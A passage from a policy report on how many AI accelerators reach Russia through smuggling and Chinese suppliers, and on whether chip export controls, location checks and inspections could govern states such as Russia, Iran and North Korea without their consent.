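Imports still fell, and Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who keeps in touch with AI specialists there, told the Journal that the country's GPUs were "not nearly enough even for current needs". The Journal does not give the prewar total in dollars, so the 84% fall cannot be converted into a number of H100s. For every $100 million of yearly imports before the war, $16 million would remain, enough for about 320 H100s at $50,000 each.

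Some much larger sums in the press have little to do with accelerators. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia* traces the entire sum to one Hong Kong address. According to the article itself, the New York Times examined nearly 800,000 shipments and found that more than 6,000 companies had sent almost $4 billion of restricted goods through six countries and territories. The three companies at the Hong Kong address sent only $15 million of chips. Tom's Hardware's article on Yle repeats the mistake and describes Russia's $1.7 billion of chip imports in 2023 as Intel and AMD products, though according to Forsal.pl that sum covered all manufacturers.

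The price per item often shows what kind of chip a shipment contained. Cybernews' *Russia smuggles in sanctioned Western tech disguised as sex toys* covers a Ukrainian investigation of NuanQin Technology, a Shenzhen company that presents itself as an adult toy maker. One of its shipments to Russia contained 10,000 integrated circuits worth $17,214. The circuits may have been useful in weapons, but at $1.72 each they were not AI accelerators.

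### How much computing power reaches Russia

The table converts each finding into H100-equivalents, counting only data-centre accelerators, and compares it with the 36,000 a year that NM-Tech's plant could in theory make.

| Finding | Period | Value | H100-equivalents | Share of 36,000 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg: Dell servers through India | April–August 2024 | About $300 million | 8,000–9,200 | 22–26% | Final users unknown |
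| Yle: Nvidia products in customs data | Since February 2022 | At least $108 million | 0–3,300 | 0–9% | Models unknown |
| WireScreen: Runli's offer | October 2026 | About $80 million | 0–1,600 | 0–4% | No confirmed sale |
| Wall Street Journal: AI-related chips | 2024 compared with prewar | Down 84% | Cannot be converted | – | No dollar total; servers apparently left out |

Bloomberg's and Yle's findings add up to between 8,000 and 12,500. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took more than fifty times as much into China. Even so, Russia got more from one Indian exporter in five months than NM-Tech could realistically make in two years.

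It is hard to judge how much the records miss, but experience with China suggests it could be a lot. C4ADS (2026) searched trade data for restricted Nvidia GPUs diverted to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. That would buy 270 to 410 H100s, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling into China. This ratio cannot be applied to Russia, because C4ADS was documenting routes rather than estimating a total, but recorded shipments are clearly a minimum.

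A Russian total of 10,000 to 30,000 would fit both the records and the shortage that Podorozhnyy describes, although nobody has the data to confirm it. At $50,000 each, 30,000 H100s would cost $1.5 billion. NM-Tech had spent about that much on Fab-200 by July 2025, so the Russian state could have paid for them. Finding a seller would be harder. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that English, Kelly and Zheng allegedly tried to order 750 servers for $170 million in the United States by inventing buyers in Thailand, and that a supplier's compliance checks stopped the deal. Those servers were meant for China, but an order of that size for Russia would attract the same scrutiny.

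Large systems also need maintenance. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Russian operators can replace fans and power supplies themselves and reuse accelerators from broken servers, so the lack of support probably does more to shorten a cluster's useful life than to stop anyone from building one.

On this evidence, smuggling has given Russia far more accelerators than a few laboratories would use, but probably too few to compete with the largest AI companies. The speed of the Indian shipments matters more for proliferation concerns than the total does. In five months, one drugmaker with no obvious need for AI servers sent Russia more than 5,000 accelerators, the number Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide.

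### Small modules in missiles and drones

Nvidia's small Jetson Orin modules also turn up in weapons, including the V2U drone and the modified Shahed. Ukrainian military intelligence recently identified another in the S-71, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine has found at least nine Nvidia components in Russian drones and missiles.

These modules provide little computing power when measured in H100-equivalents. One H100 does as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 65 Orin NX modules, which are mid-range and cost roughly $700 each. Ten thousand of them would cost about $7 million and equal only about 150 H100s, but they could equip 10,000 drones. If a large part of the $108 million Yle reported went on Jetsons, it greatly increased Russia's supply of weapons that can recognise a target, while adding little to its capacity to train AI models.

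TechRadar expects B300 servers, by contrast, to be more useful for design, simulation and training than on board anything that flies. A developer could also train a vision model on a few data-centre accelerators and then load a smaller version onto thousands of Jetsons. Blocking the servers would slow the development of new models but would not disable the Jetsons already in drones.

Jetsons are also much harder to control. An eight-accelerator server weighs about 100 kilograms and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a seller has good reason to ask who wants it. A Jetson fits in a palm, and hobbyists, universities and factories routinely buy them. Cybernews reports that Nvidia calls the modules consumer-grade products and says Russia may have obtained them from resellers Nvidia doesn't control. But President Zelensky told Newsmax that a company able to control its supply channels is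 responsible for where its products end up.

Nvidia could probably do more, such as limiting how many modules a new distributor can buy and investigating serial numbers recovered from wreckage. *Российские компании закупили ускорители Nvidia более чем на 100 млн евро* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not answer Yle's question about how it monitors sanctions compliance. But even a careful manufacturer would struggle to track a $700 part through several resellers. The US Congress acknowledged a similar problem in its 2018 export-control law, which states that controls by one country on widely available goods are generally less effective.

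### The licensing rule of 19 November 2026

The new US rule on remote access to accelerators also tightens controls on countries through which the hardware is diverted. It requires a US licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them to a new owner within one of those countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Commerce Department chose the five because of what it calls "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", The Vanguard USA reports, and the commerce secretary may add others.

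Runli's offer shows how the licensing rules changed on 19 November. Before then, a Malaysian dealer could usually buy B300 servers and sell them to another Malaysian company without a licence. The first step that clearly broke US rules was sending them to Hong Kong, which the United States has treated as part of China for export controls since December 2020. Now the sale inside Malaysia also needs a licence, so US officials can ask the seller who the next owner is, and can act while the servers are still in a country that wants American chips.

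Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, which lets American cloud companies keep building data centres in the region. Shipments already in transit when the rule appeared have 30 days to arrive. The United Arab Emirates, another source of the goods in Yle's data, has separate terms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a licence requirement there with an exception for approved organisations, and A&O Shearman says officials will normally grant the licences.

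Holland & Knight also note that the Commerce Department now says the older licence requirement for companies based in arms-embargoed countries has always applied when such a company is the real buyer, directly or indirectly, even if the chips go to somebody else. A Thai or Malaysian firm that buys servers on behalf of a Russian customer therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that they were delivered outside Russia.

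The restriction on large rentals to such companies also covers accelerators that a foreign data centre had already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. This matters less to Russian buyers, who mostly seem to want the hardware itself.

The rule has three large gaps for Russia. Its five countries do not include India, Turkey or Serbia, which all appear in the findings on Russian supply. It covers only advanced accelerators, and a Jetson Orin is too slow to count as one. It also cannot recover servers that have already reached Hong Kong. US rules banned sending a Jetson or an H100 to Russia long before November, but a reseller in Foshan may face little risk of punishment by a US court.

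The rule's effect will therefore depend largely on enforcement in the transit countries. Malaysia's trade minister said on 18 November that investigations into suspected re-exports were under way but that he had not yet seen documentary proof. Malaysian data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The US Commerce Department has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The US export-control agency is asking for more than 1,000 staff, but David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that China-related cases have priority. That priority may still help limit Russia's supply, since most of it passes through China and Hong Kong.

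On the day the rule took effect, Runli warned its Russian followers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong "no longer guarantees the possibility of legal ...". Shipping servers on to Russia had never been legal, so the warning probably reflects concern about getting them out of Malaysia at all. If the controls work, Runli and its competitors should stop advertising Malaysian stock, and the price of a B300 server in Hong Kong should rise further above the American price.

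## Chinese accelerators as Russia's alternative supply

Huawei and several smaller Chinese companies design their own accelerators, and the US government has much less control over who buys them than over who buys Nvidia's. By early December 2026, a few Russian companies had bought or tested these chips, but nobody had announced a delivery large enough to matter nationally. Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, but if Russia obtained 1% of the 2026 production target for Huawei's main AI chip, it would gain about 2,900 H100-equivalents, roughly what NM-Tech's plant might realistically make in a year.

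### What Sberbank wants and what has arrived

On 20 May 2026, during Putin's visit to Beijing, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, told Russian state television that he hoped GigaChat could gradually start using Chinese chips. He said the bank was not yet running any, according to Ведомости's *Греф заявил о планах использовать китайские чипы для GigaChat* (2026). Three sources told the newspaper that Sberbank and T-Bank had begun testing Chinese accelerators in September 2025. Reuters reports that Gref did not say which chips he wanted. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* names Huawei's Ascend 950 family as the most likely candidate.

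No delivery to Sberbank appears to have become public since then, but this is weak evidence that none is coming. According to an estimate in Tom's Hardware, an Ascend processor takes eight months to finish once work on the wafer starts, so chips started the day after Gref spoke would not have been ready until late January 2027. A bank under sanctions also has little reason to publicize its suppliers. The Tom's Hardware article lists "Chinese alternatives" among the hardware Sberbank already uses, which contradicts Gref unless it refers to test machines.

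Sberbank's own chip will not fill the gap. On 30 November the bank presented a prototype optoelectronic processor that performs just over 1 trillion operations a second, according to Kommersant's *«Сбер» разработал собственный чип для ИИ-вычислений* (2026). About a thousand of these processors would match one H100, assuming the two chips' speed figures count the same kind of operation.

VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, announced in April that it had installed its first Chinese GPUs in March, had begun trial operation and would replace its Nvidia chips in stages, РИА Новости reports. The bank did not disclose the supplier, price or number of chips, according to Rambler's *ВТБ уходит от чипов Nvidia к их конкурентам из Китая*.

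Some of VTB's chips may be in China. Rambler places the March tests at an AI centre that the bank is setting up there, and rb.ru's *Греф заявил о планах Сбера перейти на китайские чипы для GigaChat* also describes Chinese chips in use at the centre. The working cluster is more likely to be in Russia, because a bank would probably not send its customers' documents and phone calls abroad for processing. Vadim Kulik, a deputy to VTB's chief executive, praised the chips but admitted that companies have trouble finding and testing Chinese technology and bringing it into Russia on an industrial scale.

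### Why Huawei has few chips to spare

Huawei aims to produce about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. SMIC makes them on a 7 nm-class process called N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to expose the finest patterns several times, and it gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does on equivalent processes. Huawei sent samples to customers in January and expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. Because the production cycle is so long, Huawei cannot quickly make more chips for a new customer.

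ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has ordered $5.6 billion of 950PRs. A card cost about 60,000 yuan ($8,900) at the start of the year and more than 80,000 ($12,000) now, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. At those prices, ByteDance's order alone would take roughly 60% to 85% of the year's target, unless the sum also covers servers and other equipment. Alibaba and Tencent have also placed large orders.

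Memory is also scarce. Since the United States tightened controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have relied increasingly on the grey market, where HBM typically costs several times what foreign buyers pay. Huawei says the Ascend 950 series uses its own memory designs, but it has not said who makes them. Huawei raised the indicated price of its next chip, the 950DT, by 20% to 50% within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000).

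Artem Karanovich, a consulting director at the Russian IT company T1, gives a very different account of supply. He said some Chinese manufacturers would sell Russia any quantity it wanted, including tens of thousands of cards within months, at about two-thirds of Nvidia's price, according to Rambler's *Российские разработчики нейросетей готовы перейти на китайские чипы*. He didn't name the manufacturers and may have meant Huawei's smaller rivals, but they are also short of chips. One of them, Iluvatar CoreX, has doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 units and handed over GPUs it had set aside for its own use, a source told The Standard. Karanovich's claim is much weaker evidence than a delivery would be, especially since T1 is VTB's partner in bringing Chinese hardware to Russia and benefits if customers believe supply is plentiful.

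The shortage may ease, as SMIC wants to increase its 7 and 5 nm capacity fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and Huawei is adding two fabs. Huawei has also brought its next-generation Ascend 960DT forward by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027, but the company still faces serious limits on memory and production, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine.

### What 1% would give Russia

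Huawei rates the 950PR at 1.56 × 10^15 operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, according to CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США. Huawei выпустила новый ИИ-чип* (2026). With the usual halving of speed for each doubling of number length, the chip should manage about 0.39 × 10^15 in 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.39 of an H100. One per cent of Huawei's target then gives

750,000 × 0.01 × 0.39 ≈ 2,900 H100-equivalents

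| Supply | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Elbrus-16S chips reportedly delivered | 3–14 | By June 2026 |
| 1% of Huawei's 950PR target | 2,900 | One year |
| NM-Tech at 90 nm, limited by packaging and links | 3,000 | Each year, from 2028 at the earliest |
| Western accelerators in trade records | 8,000–12,500 | February 2022 to late 2026 |
| 5% of Huawei's 950PR target | 14,600 | One year |

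Recorded Western shipments average 1,700 to 2,600 H100-equivalents a year. If Russia received 1% of Huawei's target, about 2,900 H100-equivalents, that would at least double the flow. It would also be almost three times the 1 exaflop in Russia's national AI strategy, if the strategy counts in 16-bit arithmetic. But the world adds 2,900 H100-equivalents in about two hours. If SMIC's yields limited production to 500,000 chips, Russia's 1% would be about 1,950 H100-equivalents.

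Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the faster H200 for inference, which would make 7,500 chips equivalent to more than 7,500 H100s. The published specifications do not support that estimate. The H100 lacks 4-bit circuits, but its 8-bit arithmetic is faster than the 950PR's 4-bit arithmetic, and the H100's memory delivers data more than twice as fast.

Memory speed matters because it limits how fast a language model can write its answer. The model first processes the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 35 gigabytes in 4-bit form, so it fits in the 950PR's 112 gigabytes. But at 1.4 terabytes a second the chip needs 25 milliseconds to read it, which limits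 a single answer to about 40 tokens a second. The 950DT, whose memory moves 4 terabytes a second, could write nearly three times as fast. Huawei built the 950PR for processing requests and the 950DT for writing answers and training, so Sberbank would need both chips to run and develop GigaChat entirely on Huawei hardware.

Russia could afford 7,500 cards. At 80,000 yuan each, they would cost about $90 million, a quarter of what Sberbank paid in January for its stake in the chipmaker Element. That is about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly $50,000 for smuggled Nvidia hardware. A Russian buyer might have to pay more than ByteDance does, but even at a 50% markup, the same computing power would be cheaper than from a smuggler. The cards would draw about 4.5 megawatts, which a large Russian data centre could supply.

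### The cost of leaving Nvidia

A company that switches to Huawei's chips also has to move its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN. Developers who only run a popular model can often use a version that someone else has adapted. Those who train large models must replace routines they tuned for Nvidia's chips, check that the results still agree, and get many chips to exchange data without stalling.

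In August 2026, Rubytech, a Russian company that sells servers and software as packaged systems, ran the Cotype 3 language model on eight Chinese GPUs with MWS AI, part of the telecoms group MTS. The model ran stably and matched an H100 system in common inference tasks, according to Rubytech's account in CNews' *Группа Rubytech протестировала российские LLM на китайских GPU* (2026). Software tuning made the system 2 to 2.2 times as fast. Rubytech plans to sell the system, which gives it a reason to choose flattering tests.

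Rubytech expects a full commercial launch in 2027, according to Ведомости's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026). Market participants told the newspaper that they did not expect Chinese chips to replace Nvidia's on a large scale yet. The tests showed that Russian models can run on Chinese chips, but not that Rubytech can get the chips in quantity, since it needed only eight.

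T1 has tested more widely, with over 20 models and more than 1,000 runs, and its results are more mixed. CNews' *ИТ-холдинг «Т1» проверил более 20 ИИ-моделей на альтернативах Nvidia* (2026) reports that Chinese accelerators cut the cost of document assistants and knowledge-base searches by a factor of 2 to 2.5, with answers of similar quality. In computer vision they were competitive on price but slower. T1 recommends keeping Nvidia chips for training and for running the largest models. It also says that replacing one H100 with a Chinese C550 saves more than 2 million roubles (about $25,000) a year in the cloud, but the H100 in that comparison was underused, so a company that kept its H100s busy would save less, or nothing.

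Chinese accelerators' weakness in training matters less to Russia than it would to a country at the frontier of AI. CNews Analytics, the research arm of CNews, interviewed large customers and manufacturers between July and September 2026 and found that most demand was for inference and that few companies needed large clusters. This favours Chinese chips, but the Russian servers in the same study still rely on Nvidia. Delta Computers' largest model holds up to 24 H200s, and a machine from the Russian maker Trinity holds eight.

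Sales figures confirm Nvidia's large lead. Its cards made up about 84% of the GPU-based accelerators sold in Russia in 2025, according to figures from the research firm TAdviser cited by Tom's Hardware. Russians spent 62.7 billion roubles on these accelerators, or roughly $750 million at that year's exchange rate. That would buy 15,000 H100-equivalents at the smugglers' price, but an unknown share went on gaming cards, including the best-selling model, the RTX 4060. These sales support the suspicion that trade records miss much of the Nvidia hardware entering Russia. Karanovich puts the market at 257.6 billion roubles, four times as much, perhaps because he includes servers or covers a different period.

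Russian institutions are nevertheless preparing for a shift to Chinese hardware. In November 2026 the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology set up a centre to help companies run AI on it, CNews reports. A government working group has proposed temporarily allowing foreign chips for AI in state bodies and critical infrastructure if the chips meet security requirements, according to rb.ru. If the government agrees, Chinese suppliers will gain customers that can wait and do not have to make a profit.

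### Chinese models in Russian data centres

Russia's dependence on Chinese AI models is growing much faster than its supply of Chinese chips. MTS's cloud customers used 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times the total for all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). On Yandex's platform, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 21.2% of all tokens and DeepSeek for 13.5%, compared with 7.5% for OpenAI's open-weight models.

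Some Russian models are also built on Chinese ones. T-Bank built its T-lite and T-Pro models on Qwen and says that starting from an existing model saves up to 90% of the cost of training a new one, according to The Russia Program. Because Russia is short of accelerators, this saving helps it more than a modest shipment of chips would.

Russia's dependence on Chinese models gives Beijing less power than dependence on Chinese chips would. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a Russian company has downloaded, though Chinese developers could stop publishing new ones. Installed accelerators would also keep working, but their owner would need replacements, spare parts and software updates, and would need more chips every year if its computing needs grew.

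Dependence on Chinese models and dependence on Chinese chips may reinforce each other. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei early access that it denied to Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. In late November it released further software improvements for the 950DT. A Russian company that already uses DeepSeek will find it easier to move to Huawei, because developers in China have done the hardest part of the adaptation.

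### Two readings of Beijing's interest

One view is that China will supply Russia because it gains a customer with no other supplier. Russian buyers would provide revenue, a market outside China and more developers familiar with Huawei's software. In May Putin and Xi signed a declaration calling for closer cooperation on AI. Allen Maggard of C4ADS sees the two countries' electronics industries opening up to each other, probably on terms that favour China, and Element has reportedly begun making chips in China for Chinese cars. Maggard thinks Moscow would prefer a joint technology bloc to simple dependence. But Russia can offer little that Huawei lacks, so its bargaining position is weak.

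China may, however, have better uses for its chips than selling them to Russia. Beijing wants companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop relying on Nvidia, and accelerators sold to Sberbank would not be available to them. Chinese suppliers also fear secondary sanctions (penalties on foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned country), which have already made Chinese foundries wary of Russian processor orders. Huawei has less to lose because it is already under heavy US restrictions, but sanctions could badly hurt a smaller accelerator company that still depends on foreign memory or investors.

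Western governments do not always carry out such penalties. In late May the European Commission proposed suspending restrictions on the Chinese chipmaker Yangzhou Yangjie for nine months because European carmakers were running out of chips. It had added the company to a package of sanctions on Russia barely a month earlier. Huawei could not count on the same treatment, since European industry does not need its accelerators.

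Both readings imply that deliveries in 2026 will be small and discreet, and will come from unnamed suppliers. China could keep Russia interested with a few thousand chips without making its own companies wait noticeably longer, because ByteDance's order is at least 60 times as large as Russia's hypothetical 1%. The shortage better explains the lack of large deliveries so far, since it also affects Chinese buyers whom Beijing clearly wants to help. But it gives little indication of what China will do once it has chips to spare.

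Sales in 2027 and 2028 should therefore be more revealing. If SMIC expands as planned and prices in China fall, but Russia still gets few chips, then fear of sanctions or a political decision must be limiting supply. A large delivery to Sberbank while ByteDance was still waiting for chips would be strong evidence that Beijing values the Russian connection for its own sake.

If Huawei sold directly to Russians, sent engineers and charged about what it charges Alibaba, Beijing would almost certainly have approved the sales. Cards that reached Moscow through brokers at twice the Chinese price would look more like leakage from the Chinese market. The chip model matters too, because older Ascend 910Cs could be surplus, whereas Chinese developers want 950DTs and 960DTs for training.

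Russian companies may reveal some of this themselves. Rubytech will have to tell customers which GPUs its packaged systems contain and how soon it can deliver the systems, and VTB has promised to keep replacing Nvidia chips. If Nvidia's 84% share of Russian accelerator sales has barely changed by the end of 2027, Chinese supply will have remained marginal despite the two governments' declarations.

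## Whether chip governance can cover these states without their consent

If the United States and China agreed on controls, they could limit how many new accelerators reach Russia, Iran and North Korea, even if none of the three consented. They could do far less about accelerators already in those countries, where inspectors cannot go and owners can keep them offline. Chip controls could also do little to stop these states from running a powerful model that someone else had trained and released.

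### The argument and where it is weak

The case for governing these states through their suppliers has three steps:

1. Russia, Iran and North Korea make almost no accelerators.
2. Nearly every accelerator they hold therefore came from a Western or Chinese supply chain.
3. Any control applied in those supply chains, whether a refused sale or a feature built into the chip, therefore reaches the three states too.

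The first step is sound for now, since even NM-Tech's plant might realistically make only about 3,000 H100-equivalents a year, from 2028 at the earliest. The second step follows from the first, and also covers Russian designs such as Baikal's, which a foreign foundry would have to make. The third step combines two very different powers. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, but it can control the chip after the sale only through a feature that keeps working when the owner is hostile.

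Few if any of the accelerators already in Russia (perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents) can have such a feature, because Nvidia is still developing one. Nvidia could write new firmware for older chips, but, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out, owners could choose not to install it. The chips will not wear out soon either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year, equivalent to 45 in every 10,000. Smuggled machines without Nvidia's support probably fail faster, but most should still run long after commercial data centres have replaced theirs.

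Consumer graphics cards are another gap. About six RTX 4090 gaming cards match one H100 in rated arithmetic speed. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, and 54 of these cards, with 24 gigabytes each, would exceed the memory limit. The treaty would also require permission to export any chip made at 28 nm or finer to a country outside the agreement. That rule covers gaming cards but also most phones and laptops, and no customs service could check them all. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis.

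Chinese accelerators are a larger problem because Huawei has no reason to build in an American location check. If Nvidia's chips reported their location and Huawei's did not, Russian buyers would have one more reason to choose Huawei. The third step therefore works only if Beijing requires similar features or limits sales.

Rented computing is easier to control, because the accelerators stay in the provider's building. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer turned away by one provider can also split a job among several. The new US rule on remote access applies from about 750 H100s, so a Russian developer could try to stay below that level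 at each provider.

Congress may tighten these rules further. The White House has added provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres to the proposed AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The provisions target China, but a provider that has to look for hidden Chinese owners could look for Russian ones the same way.

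Physical tampering matters most for features that limit what a chip can do. Ansari compares three ways to count a chip's operations. Designers could scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100 but would be physically exposed. They could instead put a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure. This is easier to protect, but an attacker has to defeat only one device. Reusing the performance counters that H100s already contain would be the cheapest and weakest option, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults and a chip's owner can reach them through the firmware.

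Ansari argues that such hardware can be breakable as long as a break leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors use seals in this way, to show when somebody has opened a container. But a seal is useful only if an inspector can look at it, and nobody from outside could examine an accelerator in a Russian military data centre. Chips in these three states would therefore have to resist tampering, which is a much harder standard. A licence that expires would work better there than a seal, because the chip would slow down unless its owner obtained a renewal. Even then, a state laboratory could spend years attacking a single chip and then apply what it learned to thousands of others.

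### Three tasks for an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be controlled. They divide the work into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips (which they call escape), preventing anyone from acquiring new chips outside the system, and detecting hidden chips that already exist. For each task, they ask how small a cluster can be before the available methods fail.

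One way to keep chips from escaping oversight would be to hold them all in monitored facilities. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show what the chips were doing, and the operator could rerun declared jobs to prove the declarations true. If doubts remained, the authorities could cut power to the whole building. This could work even for small clusters, but the host government would first have to let the inspectors in. Without the consent of Moscow, Tehran or Pyongyang, the monitoring would cover only the accelerators that their researchers rent in other countries.

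Keeping chips from these states depends on the producers instead. Inspectors would follow each accelerator from the fab through testing and packaging to a registered data centre, and members would normally refuse to send chips or chipmaking equipment outside the system. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work today because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the EUV machines. They also think tracking would remain effective if less computing power were enough to matter, although it would become easier to steal enough chips in transit.

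Tracking chips is the task for which the consent of Russia, Iran and North Korea matters least. It does require China's consent, since a system that tracked only TSMC's output would leave Huawei free to supply Russia. It would also have to be much stricter than present export controls. One Indian drugmaker sent Russia about 8,000 accelerators in five months. A working registry would have required someone to explain where they were going before the first servers left India.

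Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs cannot make frontier chips today, but such fabs could become feasible as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. Even then, a small fab would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips, so inspectors would start missing hidden data centres before they started missing hidden fabs.

That makes detection the weakest part of the scheme. Company records and other public information can identify the owners of many chips, but not all. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even if Russia had 30,000 smuggled H100s, they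 would make up only 3% of that million, so a worldwide count cannot show whether Russia has them.

Analysts can reliably find data centres in satellite images if they use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and nobody has tried to hide them. The cooling equipment is the best clue (see table).

| Cluster | Power | What is visible from outside | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
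| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to hide | None known in the three countries |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers on a fairly small building | The H100s shipped through India, if one buyer kept them together |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Iran's planned national platform, with about 400 |
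| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | A dozen smuggled servers |

The 10-megawatt limit is based on a single analysis that used software to search satellite images for data centres. The software found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources. However, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that a state trying to hide its chips could have a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

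Most other methods of detection are hard to use against these states. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the country's airspace, and electricity records have to come from the local utility. If North Korea spent 5% of the $6.3 billion stolen from Binance in October 2026 on smuggled H100s, the cluster would use about 8 megawatts, just below the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Russia's accelerators are probably spread over many buildings, most of which would use even less power.

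However, governments often reveal their computing projects themselves. Iranian officials announced their national platform, named the university that housed it and published its expected capacity, so finding it did not require satellite imagery. Defectors and intelligence sources can expose projects that officials keep quiet. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), early nuclear inspections concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, most seriously in Iraq. The later system, in which inspectors had wider rights and followed up tips from national intelligence agencies, has had no known major failure. Inspectors still needed a government's permission to enter the country, but intelligence agencies could gather tips without it.

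### What a location check would show

Location checks are meant to detect accelerators as they leave the legal market. In the version closest to deployment, a server times the chip's reply to a challenge, and a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The chip signs the reply with a secret key that no other chip has, so a different chip cannot answer in its place.

If a broker took a B300 registered in Kuala Lumpur to Moscow, about 8,100 km away, a server in Kuala Lumpur would have to wait at least 54 milliseconds for a reply, compared with a few milliseconds for a chip in the same city. The delay would be good evidence that the chip had moved, although congestion or a roundabout connection can also slow a reply. It would not show where the chip had gone. To place the chip in Russia, investigators would need a quick reply to a server near the Russian border, which the new owner could prevent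 by delaying every answer.

The owner would probably disconnect the chip from the internet. A cluster can train and run models without an outside connection, so this would barely hinder a military laboratory. The authorities would then know only that a chip registered in Malaysia had stopped responding, though they could still question the registered buyer and stop further sales to it. A location check doesn't disable the chip, so it would work as well in Moscow as it had in Kuala Lumpur unless it also needed a licence to run.

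Avellar and Grunewald examine this method along with others that the United States could introduce within about a year. They estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which Nvidia could easily afford. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its Blackwell generation. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they respond only when they are switched on and connected. An adversary could also take over one of the servers, or use very fast private links to make a chip seem closer than it is.

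The other checks rely more on people and paperwork:

| Check | How it works | If the chip has gone to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Auditors trace a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Careless smugglers leave gaps, but forged papers may pass |
| Customer checks | Exporters look for hidden owners and links to sanctioned companies | May stop the sale beforehand, but cannot trace the chip afterwards |
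| On-site inspection | Officials compare serial numbers with their records | The chip is missing, unless someone has left a convincing replica |
| Random return | The owner must bring a named chip to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours | The owner misses the deadline |

Replica servers could fool inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work.

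Random returns would be best at catching large diversions. Suppose officials recalled one in every thousand registered accelerators each year. If 8,000 had gone to Russia, officials would recall eight of them in an average year, and the chance of recalling none would be about 1 in 3,000. If only one server with eight accelerators had gone, the chance of missing it in a given year would be more than 99%. The United States would first need a registry of who owns which chip, which it doesn't have.

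All these checks work much better against future shipments than past ones. Erich Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that smugglers usually buy through a shell company in a third country, which relabels the chips, ships them on and disappears. Most of the companies that Yle found selling Nvidia products to Russia made only one such shipment. By the time a chip failed to respond to a location check, there might be no company left to punish.

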